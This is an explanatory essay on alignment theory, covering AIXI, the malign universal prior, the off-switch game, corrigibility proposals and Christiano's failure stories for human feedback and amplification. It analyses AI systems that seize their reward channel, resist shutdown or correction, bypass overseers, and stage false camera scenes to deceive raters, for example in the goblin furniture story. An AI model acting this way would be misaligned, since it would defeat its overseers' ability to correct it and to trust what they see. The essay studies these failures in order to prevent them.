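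Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of ideal intelligence, but it also suggests an obvious alignment proposal, which is to run the best feasible approximation of AIXI and reward it whenever it does what people want. Critics have described three main ways this could end badly. Because AIXI combines several idealizations, each failure raises the question of which one caused it.

### Seizing the reward channel

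Suppose a person presses a button when satisfied, and the button sends a reward signal along a wire. AIXI's formula contains the signal but not the person's satisfaction.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, honest work earns 0.6 per step, and 1,000 steps remain. Working to the end earns 600. If AIXI instead spends 50 steps taking over the wire that carries its rewards, earning nothing during that time, and then gives itself the maximum for the other 950, it earns 950. If a failed attempt means no more reward, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds 600/950, or about 63 percent. AIXI also has a reason to stop people who might reconnect the wire, because they could end those rewards.

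Critics of reinforcement learning in general can say only that a record of rewards does not rule out an agent seizing the wire that delivers its reward. They can derive this behaviour from AIXI's formula, provided that AIXI has learned that the wire can be seized. Yudkowsky considers this derivation a turning point for the field, because AIXI's definition was exact and nobody could answer that they had meant something else.

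An agent with less computing power might never find the plan, but that protects people only as long as its search fails. Making the agent model itself as part of its world would not help either, because the failure comes from maximizing reward, and controlling the wire would still bring more of it.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, replies in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025) that the reward signal reflects the period when AIXI was devised, and that AIXI could maximize many other functions instead. He adds that choosing a function that matches human values is roughly equivalent to solving the whole alignment problem. If the function depends only on percepts, faked images can satisfy it. If it depends on things in the world, such as the number of healthy people, AIXI needs a way to find people inside every program q. One program may describe the world as atoms and another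 as patterns with no obvious parts, so a single definition of a person will not fit both.

### An agent that stands outside its world

Each program q takes AIXI's actions as input. None of these programs computes how AIXI chooses those actions, and the formula assumes that AIXI will keep choosing well at every step up to m. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change the player.

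A robot under AIXI's control might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. None of the hypotheses AIXI considers includes a computer whose destruction would change AIXI's later choices, so AIXI lacks the usual reason to protect the computer.

But an agent with a false picture of itself won't necessarily come to harm. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* points out that some programs print a finite number of percepts and then stop producing output forever, which is a fair representation of death. Such a program adds nothing to the expected reward after it stops, so AIXI avoids this outcome if all rewards are positive but seeks it if someone subtracts a constant that makes them all negative. Subtracting a constant shouldn't change what an agent does, so this is a fragile basis for self-preservation. Wyeth also suggests a signal like pain to warn the agent before damage is fatal, which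 seems to be how evolution protected people long before anyone understood the brain.

The problem here comes from the separation between agent and world. AIXItl has the same separation, even though it limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. But unlimited computing power makes the separation harder to remove. AIXI considers only computable programs and is not computable itself, so it can't appear among its own hypotheses or fully model a second AIXI. AIXItl has a similar difficulty, because it runs so many programs that it takes longer than any one of them is allowed to.

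### Putting the agent into its world

The simplest repair is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and predict all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and test it in one of the easiest possible environments, where every percept repeats the last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the entire correct sequence of percepts shrinks to zero. A person would notice the rule almost immediately, and ordinary AIXI learns it too.

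The proof needs an opponent who picks a sequence of actions that no program could generate. In use, joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also show that a small change, rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1, lets the agent learn every deterministic environment. Their counterexample removes a guarantee without showing that the agent would fail in practice.

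A more thorough repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would make itself false. Researchers at MIRI used it to define a version of AIXI that does belong to its own set of hypotheses. An ordinary program can approximate one such oracle, giving answers that converge if it runs forever, but no one has shown that this is possible for AIXI.

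*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that considers whole universes containing itself and predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. This changes how it plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats its copy as a separate part of the environment, which cooperates with some fixed probability p, expects 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting, so it always defects. The embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

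Embedding also brings a new way to fail. An ordinary agent that believes any departure from its routine leads to disaster will never depart from it, so it never finds out that the belief is false. An embedded agent can go wrong more easily, because it may take the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues list further limits. Their agents are still impossible to compute, they can predict one another only if all of them consult the same oracle, and nobody has shown how such an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or method of deciding. The agents still maximize reward, so the argument about the wire applies to them unchanged.

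### Agents inside the hypotheses

The remaining counterexample concerns the weights 2^(−ℓ(q)), known as the universal prior or Solomonoff prior. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that agents inside the programs could steer the prior's predictions. The argument does not depend on a reward signal, so it would also apply to a system that only makes predictions.

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record next. One program that fits the past data simulates our universe from its simple beginning and outputs what the camera records. Most of its code specifies where the camera is. Another program simulates a different universe, in which a civilization evolves, and outputs what is written at a location the civilization controls. The civilization's members work out that somebody elsewhere may be making decisions with a universal prior. They simulate our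 world, write correct predictions at that location until they gain credibility, and then write a false one when a decision matters to them. The prior doesn't penalize running time, so simulating a universe for billions of years barely lowers a program's probability.

If one of the two programs is 10 bits shorter than the other, it has 1,024 times the weight. The argument therefore depends on which program is shorter, which nobody can calculate, and the estimates are rough. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, as an example of a simple universe. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern and a way of reading the output take about 16 bytes, and guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough for a universe with intelligent agents. By his guess, the observations leading up to an important decision contain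 at least a million bytes of information, so any program that predicts them has to be about that long, and the description of the alien universe would be a tiny part of it.

Xu also argues that the civilization can concentrate its efforts. If one decision in 1,000 is important, the civilization gains about 10 bits by ignoring the rest. If one universe in a million uses a version of the prior that favours the civilization's own universe, ignoring the others gains it about 20 more.

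*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* disputes whether the civilization could find the right spot, because its members can observe their world but not the rule that turns it into output. In one example, the rule consists of 80 instructions with three options each, which makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Intelligence can't improve a guess when there is no evidence. Christiano replies in the same discussion that the honest program has a similar problem, because a rule that reads one particular camera is also very unusual. A civilization could try many conspicuous signals at once, such as star-sized patterns of matter or record-breaking particle collisions. He thinks far more rules would pick up one of those signals than would pick up a random camera.

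Wyeth was sceptical at first, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) traces the weakness to the separation between agent and environment. The universal prior does not assume that a predictor inside the universe is receiving the data. Under this prior, the observations could come from the middle of a star, and it takes extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to something that thinks. The alien hypothesis can specify much of this with few extra bits, because a civilization that wants influence has a reason to simulate decision-makers and ignore stars.

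He still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the alien universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain agents who care about other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference also makes the hypothesis less likely.

Unlimited computing power is also part of the cause, since no real predictor can run these programs. In another sceptical treatment, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues, according to Wyeth, that a predictor that must approximate the prior would struggle to foresee what a civilization would do late in the history of a long-running universe. If the predictor can't foresee the civilization's choices, those choices can't influence it. A clever predictor might still reason about such civilizations in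 general terms and conclude that it probably lives in one of their simulations.

One proposed repair gives the predictor a finite list of programs and a time limit for each. This excludes programs that simulate whole universes, because they take far too long to run. But it also excludes programs that simulate the true laws of physics, so the predictor has to rely on shortcuts. A commenter on Wyeth's post worries that the best shortcut might be a capable reasoner with its own goals, which would bring the problem back in the form of misaligned learned models.

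*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI's behaviour depends drastically on which universal machine U is used to measure program lengths in its prior. With a bad enough choice of U, AIXI starts out so convinced that any change of action leads to disaster that it repeats one action forever. Unlimited computing power does not help, because AIXI never collects the evidence that would correct this belief. Wyeth regards this as natural, since any agent with no experience has to start from some assumptions. He suggests giving AIXI records of better behaviour to learn from.

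### Can a relaxed problem be harder?

Whether AIXI's failures are evidence about other systems depends on what people mean by assuming unlimited computing power. Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, defends the assumption as a way to find the hard parts of a problem. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles doesn't think much about petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but in an electric car they would have to plan around charging points. Computing power and data keep getting cheaper, so Wentworth treats them like petrol stations and asks what would still go wrong if both were unlimited.

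He points out that removing a constraint adds options without taking any away, so every solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one. The relaxed problem therefore can't be harder, and if it appears to be, someone has made a mistake.

In a comment, John Maxwell objects that some failures, such as the malign prior, don't appear in existing algorithms and are expected only with unlimited data and computing power. He thinks the important question is whether scaling up any algorithm would produce such a failure, or whether it is a quirk of one infinite algorithm.

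Wentworth replies that one algorithm's failure does not make the problem hard. Relaxing the problem allows people to use Solomonoff induction but does not require it. If they can avoid the malign prior by using something else, the problem is easy with or without unlimited computing power. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only when nobody knows how to solve even the relaxed version.

I think Wentworth is right, provided that the extra computing power is optional, so the developer can choose how much the system searches. If the system has to examine every action, including the rare ones that fool the overseer, the problem is different and may well be harder.

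The three counterexamples differ in strength under Wentworth's test. Nobody has specified an unbounded agent that reliably pursues what people want, so the reward-channel failure points to a hard problem. Reflective oracles solve part of the anvil problem in the unbounded setting, which suggests that some of the difficulty came from AIXI's design. The malign prior would matter far beyond AIXI if every very strong predictor had the same weakness, but nobody has shown that they all do.

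### Assuming the difficulty away

A relaxation can also make a problem too easy. Yudkowsky warns against removing the part that people find confusing. His example is an agent deciding whether to build a successor. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate exactly what the successor would do and approve it if the results were good.

To simulate its successor exactly, however, an agent has to be larger than the successor. If the simulation needs 1 percent more memory than the successor has, an agent with 1,000 gigabytes can approve a successor with at most 990. After a hundred generations, the limit is about 370 gigabytes. Agents that improve themselves would normally build successors more capable than they are, so they need a way to trust a successor without predicting its every action. Assuming exact simulation removes this difficulty, much as assuming a fixed Moon removes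 the difficulty of aiming a rocket at it.

To address the complaint, Yudkowsky adds a requirement that the agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. Researchers then studied agents that search for proofs about their successors in formal logic. This model is still very unrealistic, but nobody had a fully satisfactory design even with unlimited time for the search, so the model still included at least one part of the difficulty. Some of the trouble may have come from using logic, in which case a critic can be asked to show how reasoning with probabilities would avoid it.

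Another way to miss the difficulty is to hide it in a residual term. Someone troubled by the anvil might propose

value of an action = expected reward through the normal channel + R,

where R is the expected value of every effect the action has on the agent's own hardware. The equation mentions the anvil, but it gives no method for calculating R, and calculating R was the original problem. Yudkowsky's test is whether anybody could now write the program, given an impossibly large computer. For AIXI without the anvil, the answer is yes. For the version with R, it is no.

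### Robustness to scale

Future systems will have far less computing power than AIXI but may have far more than today's systems. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asks whether a proposal would still work if the system's capabilities changed. A proposal is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the system being too weak to find a harmful plan. One way to check is to imagine that the system fully maximized its objective. The plan to reward an approximation of AIXI fails this check because the system would take control of the wire that delivers its reward.

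A proposal that works only in the ideal case has the opposite weakness. For example, a system might act only if a predicted human would approve, and build its judgement from a long chain of such predictions. It might be safe if every prediction were perfect. But if each prediction is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 50 has about a 39 percent chance of containing at least one error. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that the company had underrated this kind of failure until recently.

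Garrabrant adds robustness to relative scale, which matters when one part of a system checks another. If the part that suggests plans becomes much more capable than the part that checks them, it can find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Giving both parts unlimited computing power hides this risk by assuming they are evenly matched.

Garrabrant accepts that people may have to rely on systems that are safe only within limits, and take care not to push them further, so he doesn't conclude that they should reject every proposal that fails at some scale. Defenders of the AIXI proposal could keep it in a narrower form by claiming safety only for agents too weak to seize their reward channel, but they would need a way to tell when an agent was approaching that limit. For stronger agents, the reward-channel counterexample rules the proposal out. The anvil problem requires a repair that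 researchers have only partly completed. On present evidence, the malign prior may be a product of the idealization.

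## The off-switch game and the assumption of a rational overseer

An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it gets no reward once it is off. So does a robot with a goal as harmless as fetching coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes removing this reason by leaving the robot unsure of what its goal should be.

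The proposal behind the off-switch game is part of a wider approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL games, which researchers also call assistance games, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot has to work this out from the human's behaviour.

### Why the robot leaves its switch alone

The robot is considering a single action. Let U be the action's value to the human, which is negative if the action does harm. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U.

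A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so deferring yields max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0. Taking averages gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

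Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Move | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because it avoids a loss of 10 in 40 percent of cases. The human's decision works like free information, which never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone who uses it correctly.

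This works only if the decision to shut the robot down depends on U. If lightning shut the robot down half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act. The same robot can therefore have a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from its owner.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability ε (epsilon). A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε, and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth

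0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

This is a case of the general formula in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which allows any beliefs about U and different error rates for good and bad actions. With an error rate of 10 percent, deferring is worth 5. At 40 percent, it is worth 2, the same as acting, and above 40 percent the robot does better by bypassing the human.

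The limit depends on how confident the robot is. If it gives probability p to U = +10, with p at least one half, deferring is worth 10p − 10ε and acting is worth 20p − 10. Deferring is better when ε < 1 − p, that is, when the human errs less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is 99 percent confident will override a human who errs 2 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and they assume that the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

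Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the human's choice responds to U. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when it has a strong opinion or the human overrules it often. A designer could inflate the robot's uncertainty to make it defer more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

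The guarantee weakens gradually as the human errs more often. In the example, each extra percentage point of error lowers the payoff by 0.1. People can estimate how often an overseer errs before they rely on the result.

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a robot has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0.

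If the robot always defers, the human can base the decision only on the version. The average payoff from running the code is −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the human allows it only on version 2.0, and the policy's expected value is 1. Under the best policy, the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from a request for permission that the code is modern, and the expected value rises to 7/4. Giving the human more information doesn't reliably make the robot defer more, and in some games it makes the robot defer less.

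In both cases the robot bypasses the human for the human's own benefit. Whether that is acceptable depends on the robot being right about the probabilities and payoffs.

### A sign error in the robot's values

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that is wrong about the payoffs. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot which action to take.

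In 10 percent of cases, however, a programmer got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it ignores the human's advice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, and each of these loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does.

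Adding an off switch doesn't help. The robot is still unsure whether continuing is worth 2 or 54, but shutting down is worth 0, so nothing it could learn about θ would make shutting down the better choice. Because it gives no probability to a negative U, it gains nothing by deferring. It also assumes that people occasionally give a wrong order, so it can attribute the shutdown order to human error.

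If programmers instead build in a rule that a shutdown order always takes effect, the human can ask for the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 in the 90 percent of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. The rule still fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the switch works.

Carey also finds a flaw in a check that Milli and colleagues had proposed. Their robot obeys every order for a trial period and keeps obeying afterwards if its model predicted those orders badly. Suppose the model treats two different actions as the same. It then predicts every order perfectly, so the robot passes the check and may from then on always perform the worse of the two actions. If the better action is shutting down, the robot may never shut down.

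### Fully updated deference

A robot without a programming error may also stop deferring once it has learned enough. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to learn about its goal, which is not the same as a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose a robot considers three goals equally likely to be the right one, and no outcome serves more than one of them. Fully achieving the right goal is worth 1. If the robot picks a goal now, its expected value is 1/3. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal with less skill, for a value of perhaps 0.5, so shutdown is better than guessing. But the robot could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If the time spent studying reduces the value by 0.05, this option is worth 0.95, so the robot has a reason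 to resist shutdown. A capable robot can foresee this from the start and resist before it has learned anything.

If the robot ends up with the goal people want, there is little need for the off switch. The danger is that every candidate goal is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a robot that believes people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour, so it asks, is told red, and makes red paperclips.

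If a designer tried to keep the robot uncertain by making its goal impossible to learn from human behaviour, the robot would have no reason to let people take over. It would instead maximize the average of the remaining goals, for example by making half paperclips and half staples.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted a related limit. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself.

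### When the assumption does the proposal's work

Carey's faulty robot and the paperclip robot share a defect. Their starting beliefs give no probability at all to what people actually want.

If a prior gives the truth zero probability, Bayes' rule can't raise it, no matter how many observations follow. If the truth instead starts at odds of one in a million, twenty observations that are each twice as likely under the truth as under the alternative bring the odds to about even.

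The assumption that the human never errs is also false, but human error isn't closely tied to the situations in which people need the switch. They need it mainly when the robot is wrong about what they want, which is also when it loses its reason to defer. In Carey's game, only a faulty robot needs switching off, because one with the correct payoffs takes the human's advice at the first step. The faulty robot ignores the order to switch off. Reducing the rate of programming errors from 10 percent to 1 percent would make such robots rarer, but the switch would still not work on any of them.

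Assuming correct beliefs about values is worse than assuming a perfect human, even if it is true more often, because it means assuming most of what the off switch was meant to ensure.

### The defenders' replies

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, answers Yudkowsky in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He thinks the paperclip example misrepresents the proposal, because it requires a designer to rule out every goal except three colours of paperclip. A sensible robot would start with weak beliefs about a wide range of goals, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. Continuing to observe is itself an action. If observing might use scarce resources or block a railway line, the robot can't be sure people would allow it, so it should ask about that too.

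Russell also denies that learning human values merely moves the difficulty elsewhere. Nobody can write down the square root of a trillion-digit number from memory, but writing a correct algorithm for square roots is real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. He doubts that anybody knows such a rule, and says a robot with a slightly wrong one wouldn't let people correct it. The robot would stop learning once more evidence no longer justified the time and resources needed to get it, which can happen long before it is certain.

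Even a perfectly rational person's action may not give a robot enough evidence to identify their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a robot infers a person's goal from an action that is among the best under two different goals, it remains uncertain which one the person has.

Russell's last reply is that a small error may not matter. If the robot's final goal still gave people 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the robot. He is right, but he is measuring the error by its result. A goal can be nearly right as a description and still lead to a terrible result. With the incomplete proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, for example, a system could deplete the one thing its proxy left out.

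Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that people can't correct. Russell's argument holds for a robot whose starting beliefs include the truth and whose programmers have made no serious mistake. A defender has to show separately that developers can build such a robot, because the theorem assumes they can.

### Utility indifference

An older idea, from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), is to compensate an agent so that it doesn't care whether people shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) tests a version of this idea against five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and it should neither prevent the press nor cause it. Any successors it builds should also obey the button, and otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. The paper calls an agent corrigible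 if it cooperates with this kind of correction.

Let N be the value of the agent's normal goal and S the value it places on shutting down properly. The agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f if somebody does, where

f = E[N | no press] − E[S | press].

Whatever the agent does first, it then expects the same value from both cases, so it won't pay anything to prevent the press.

The agent also won't give up any utility to keep the button useful. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't do even slightly more work to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. It also has a reason to press the button after bad news. Suppose N is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[N | no press]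 rises to 10. The compensation then gives the agent 10 on average after a press as well, so it builds the arm.

These counterexamples hold even when the agent's beliefs and calculations are correct, so they rule out this version, though a different one might work. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a later safety layer that agents do have an incentive to protect. Holtman's proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and he accepts that strong enough hostile forces could break the layer.

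### Nayebi's ranked goals

Another response is to stop requiring the robot to learn everything people value before it can be safe. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much N people and AI systems must communicate to agree approximately on M objectives. In the worst case, even with unlimited computing power, they need at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/d) bits, where d is the disagreement they will tolerate. If a hundred yes-or-no facts described each state of the world and every state needed its own objective, M would be about 10³⁰. The theorem shows that some sets of objectives require this much communication. It doesn't show that human values are among them, but it is a reason to look for a short list of objectives.

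Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The robot maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower goal can't outweigh a higher one. For example, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet his conditions if task scores lie between −1 and 1 and any impact that counts at all scores −½ or worse. The first score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so acting without approval lowers the sum by 20. It could add at most 12 from the third goal, 5 from the fourth and 2 from the fifth, a total of 19, so waiting always scores higher.

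This argument does not require the human to be rational. It also holds however wrong the task score is, as long as the score stays within its limits, so Carey's sign error would no longer stop the robot from waiting. The robot still needs correct scores for the higher goals, but whether it waited is much easier to specify than everything people value. Carey had asked for something similar, a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately from the rest of the system.

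If the robot's learned score and its planning are imperfect, the probability of a violation in a single round is at most a constant times the total error, which is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned score. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so a total error of 0.01 limits the probability to 3.2 percent. The bound requires the learned score to be accurate on every possible history, including unusual ones that nobody has tested it on.

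Extending the guarantee to many rounds is harder, because a robot might break a rule now to gain more later. The theorem prevents this by discounting future rewards. If a reward one round later counts γ (gamma) times as much as a reward now, Nayebi requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the largest possible score in one round. He says that larger weights can secure the first margin when γ is below ½, and that designers should cap rewards otherwise. But securing all three margins together requires γ to be below 1/10, because the third margin is at most the weight of the fourth goal and W is always more than 4.5 times that weight. With the weights above, γ has to be below 1/100. Capping the task score doesn't help, because the safety weights alone produce this limit.

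A robot that discounts the future this steeply can hardly plan. A robot might instead judge the four safety goals one round at a time and plan ahead only for the task, but the theorem doesn't cover that design.

Nayebi also proves two impossibility results. The first concerns an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of a single reward. If its possible environments include ones where it can replace all future rewards with a number more than twice as large as any real reward, no reward function meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment. This is the same problem as AIXI's wire. Ranking the goals doesn't by itself solve it, because a weighted sum is also a single number. The positive theorems don't cover this case, because their game has no action that replaces the scores.

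The second is that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. Someone could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if a given program finishes, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. People can still verify a particular agent designed to be easy to check. Nayebi also shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

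A robot that always waits for human approval can still do harm. If acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the human approves everything, the robot obeys perfectly and the result is −2. To prove that people benefit in the single-round game, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the robot off whenever, given the available information, the action is worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average. Over many rounds, his bound guarantees a benefit only if the worst safe round is worth as much as the best possible one. The robot also chooses its messages to raise its expected task score, within the limits of its higher-priority goals. If that score is wrong, the robot may pick the true statements most likely to win approval for a harmful action.

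Because humans make mistakes, the original proposal applies only to robots whose overseers make good enough decisions. Carey's sign error shows that the proposal also needs repair, since a robot that defers only if its values are correct can't be relied on to defer when they are wrong. The problem of fully updated deference means that developers can't rely on uncertainty alone to keep a capable robot safe, unless they can show that it will learn the right goal. Nayebi's design repairs part of this by making the robot wait regardless of what it believes about the task, but people still need an overseer who knows when to refuse.

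## Human feedback, iterated amplification and imitative generalization

In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), Paul Christiano considers three training methods that rely on human judgement. He starts with the simplest, human feedback, and finds a fault in it. He turns to iterated amplification to repair that fault, finds a fault there too, and turns to imitative generalization. He rejects all three as they stand because, for each one, he can tell a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong.

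By "badly wrong" he means only what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He thinks developers should be able to avoid this failure whatever neural networks turn out to be like, just as a well-written program for unzipping files should never start recording your keystrokes, however the compression works. So he asks for a competitive method that avoids egregious misalignment even in the worst case.

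This standard is demanding, but he thinks it may make the research easier. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than working out how it would behave in practice, and a researcher can use simple, extreme cases because the method is supposed to handle those too. In 2021 he estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story.

### Plans that fool the cameras

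The simplest method uses human feedback alone. An AI system watches the world through cameras and controls some motors. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will record after any series of motor actions. People watch these predicted videos and rate the futures they show, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. When the system is in use, it searches for the plan with the best predicted rating. If G(a) is the predicted video for plan a, and H(v) is the predicted rating of video v, the system chooses

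a* = arg max H(G(a)), over all plans a that the search considers.

The method can fail even if both models are perfectly accurate, because people care about what happens and H depends only on what the cameras show.

Christiano's failure story begins once the video model predicts the world better than the raters do. Some plans then gain influence through steps that the model predicts correctly but that no rater would notice or understand. The system can use this influence to take control of the cameras and stage false scenes in front of them. A staged future can look better than any real one, so the search settles on a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them for the staging. The system doesn't have to want to deceive anyone, because the search only compares ratings and the staged video has the highest. Such plans may be extremely rare, but that offers little protection when the search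 favours them.

Christiano adds details to check whether the story holds together. The plan might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody can recognize, and send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the system's task was to design a computing cluster, it could corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

Nobody can give a full example of a plan that is too subtle for people to follow. One commenter on the essay avoided this problem by making the overseers less intelligent. In the commenter's example, goblins build an AI system about as clever as an average human to assemble furniture. They rate each predicted video by how much finished furniture it shows, and they are bad at keeping track of objects they can't see. The system turns off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door, and turns the cameras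 on again. The goblins think it created the furniture by magic and reward it. They also keep replacing the furniture that vanishes from the other office, so the trick keeps working.

Christiano thinks this kind of failure is fairly likely to appear eventually, though that is far from certain and it might take a long time. He rejects the method anyway, because the story doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world.

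### Knowledge that assistants can't reach

An obvious repair is to give the raters help. In iterated amplification, developers start with an AI assistant that imitates one person's answers. The person then takes on a harder question by splitting it into, say, ten smaller ones for copies of the assistant to answer. The developers train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process. If training loses nothing, the first round gives answers worth 11 people's work, the second 111 and the third 1,111. (Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, is a related way of helping people evaluate answers.)

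Someone judging the plan involving the configuration files could ask one assistant what each file does and another whether the email might mean something different to its recipient. The assistants might uncover a trick that no rater would find alone.

In the failure story for amplification, the AI system learns a model of the world from a lot of video. Gradient descent searches through many possible models and finds a complicated mixture of low-level physics and high-level shortcuts. This model predicts what the cameras will record, as well as events out of view, such as what code is running on a computer in another room. Those predictions are economically valuable, and nothing else can replace them.

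To check a plan, people need to know what the model implies about events they can't see. With amplification, they can learn only what a person could work out by dividing the work into manageable pieces. But the model's knowledge came from a long search, and the main reason to believe the model is that it has predicted well, so people would have to divide up the search itself.

Some kinds of learning are easy to divide. If a doctor wants to know how often a symptom accompanies a disease in a million patient records, two assistants can each count the cases in half the records, and the doctor can add the two counts. The intermediate results of gradient descent can't be summarized so briefly, because each step starts from all the weights that the previous step produced. A network with a trillion weights that trains for a million steps goes through 10¹⁸ weight values, a million times as many as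 the finished network contains. In Christiano's story, the intermediate results are too complex and too numerous for the trained system to memorize, and recomputing them takes far more computation than it can do while answering a question.

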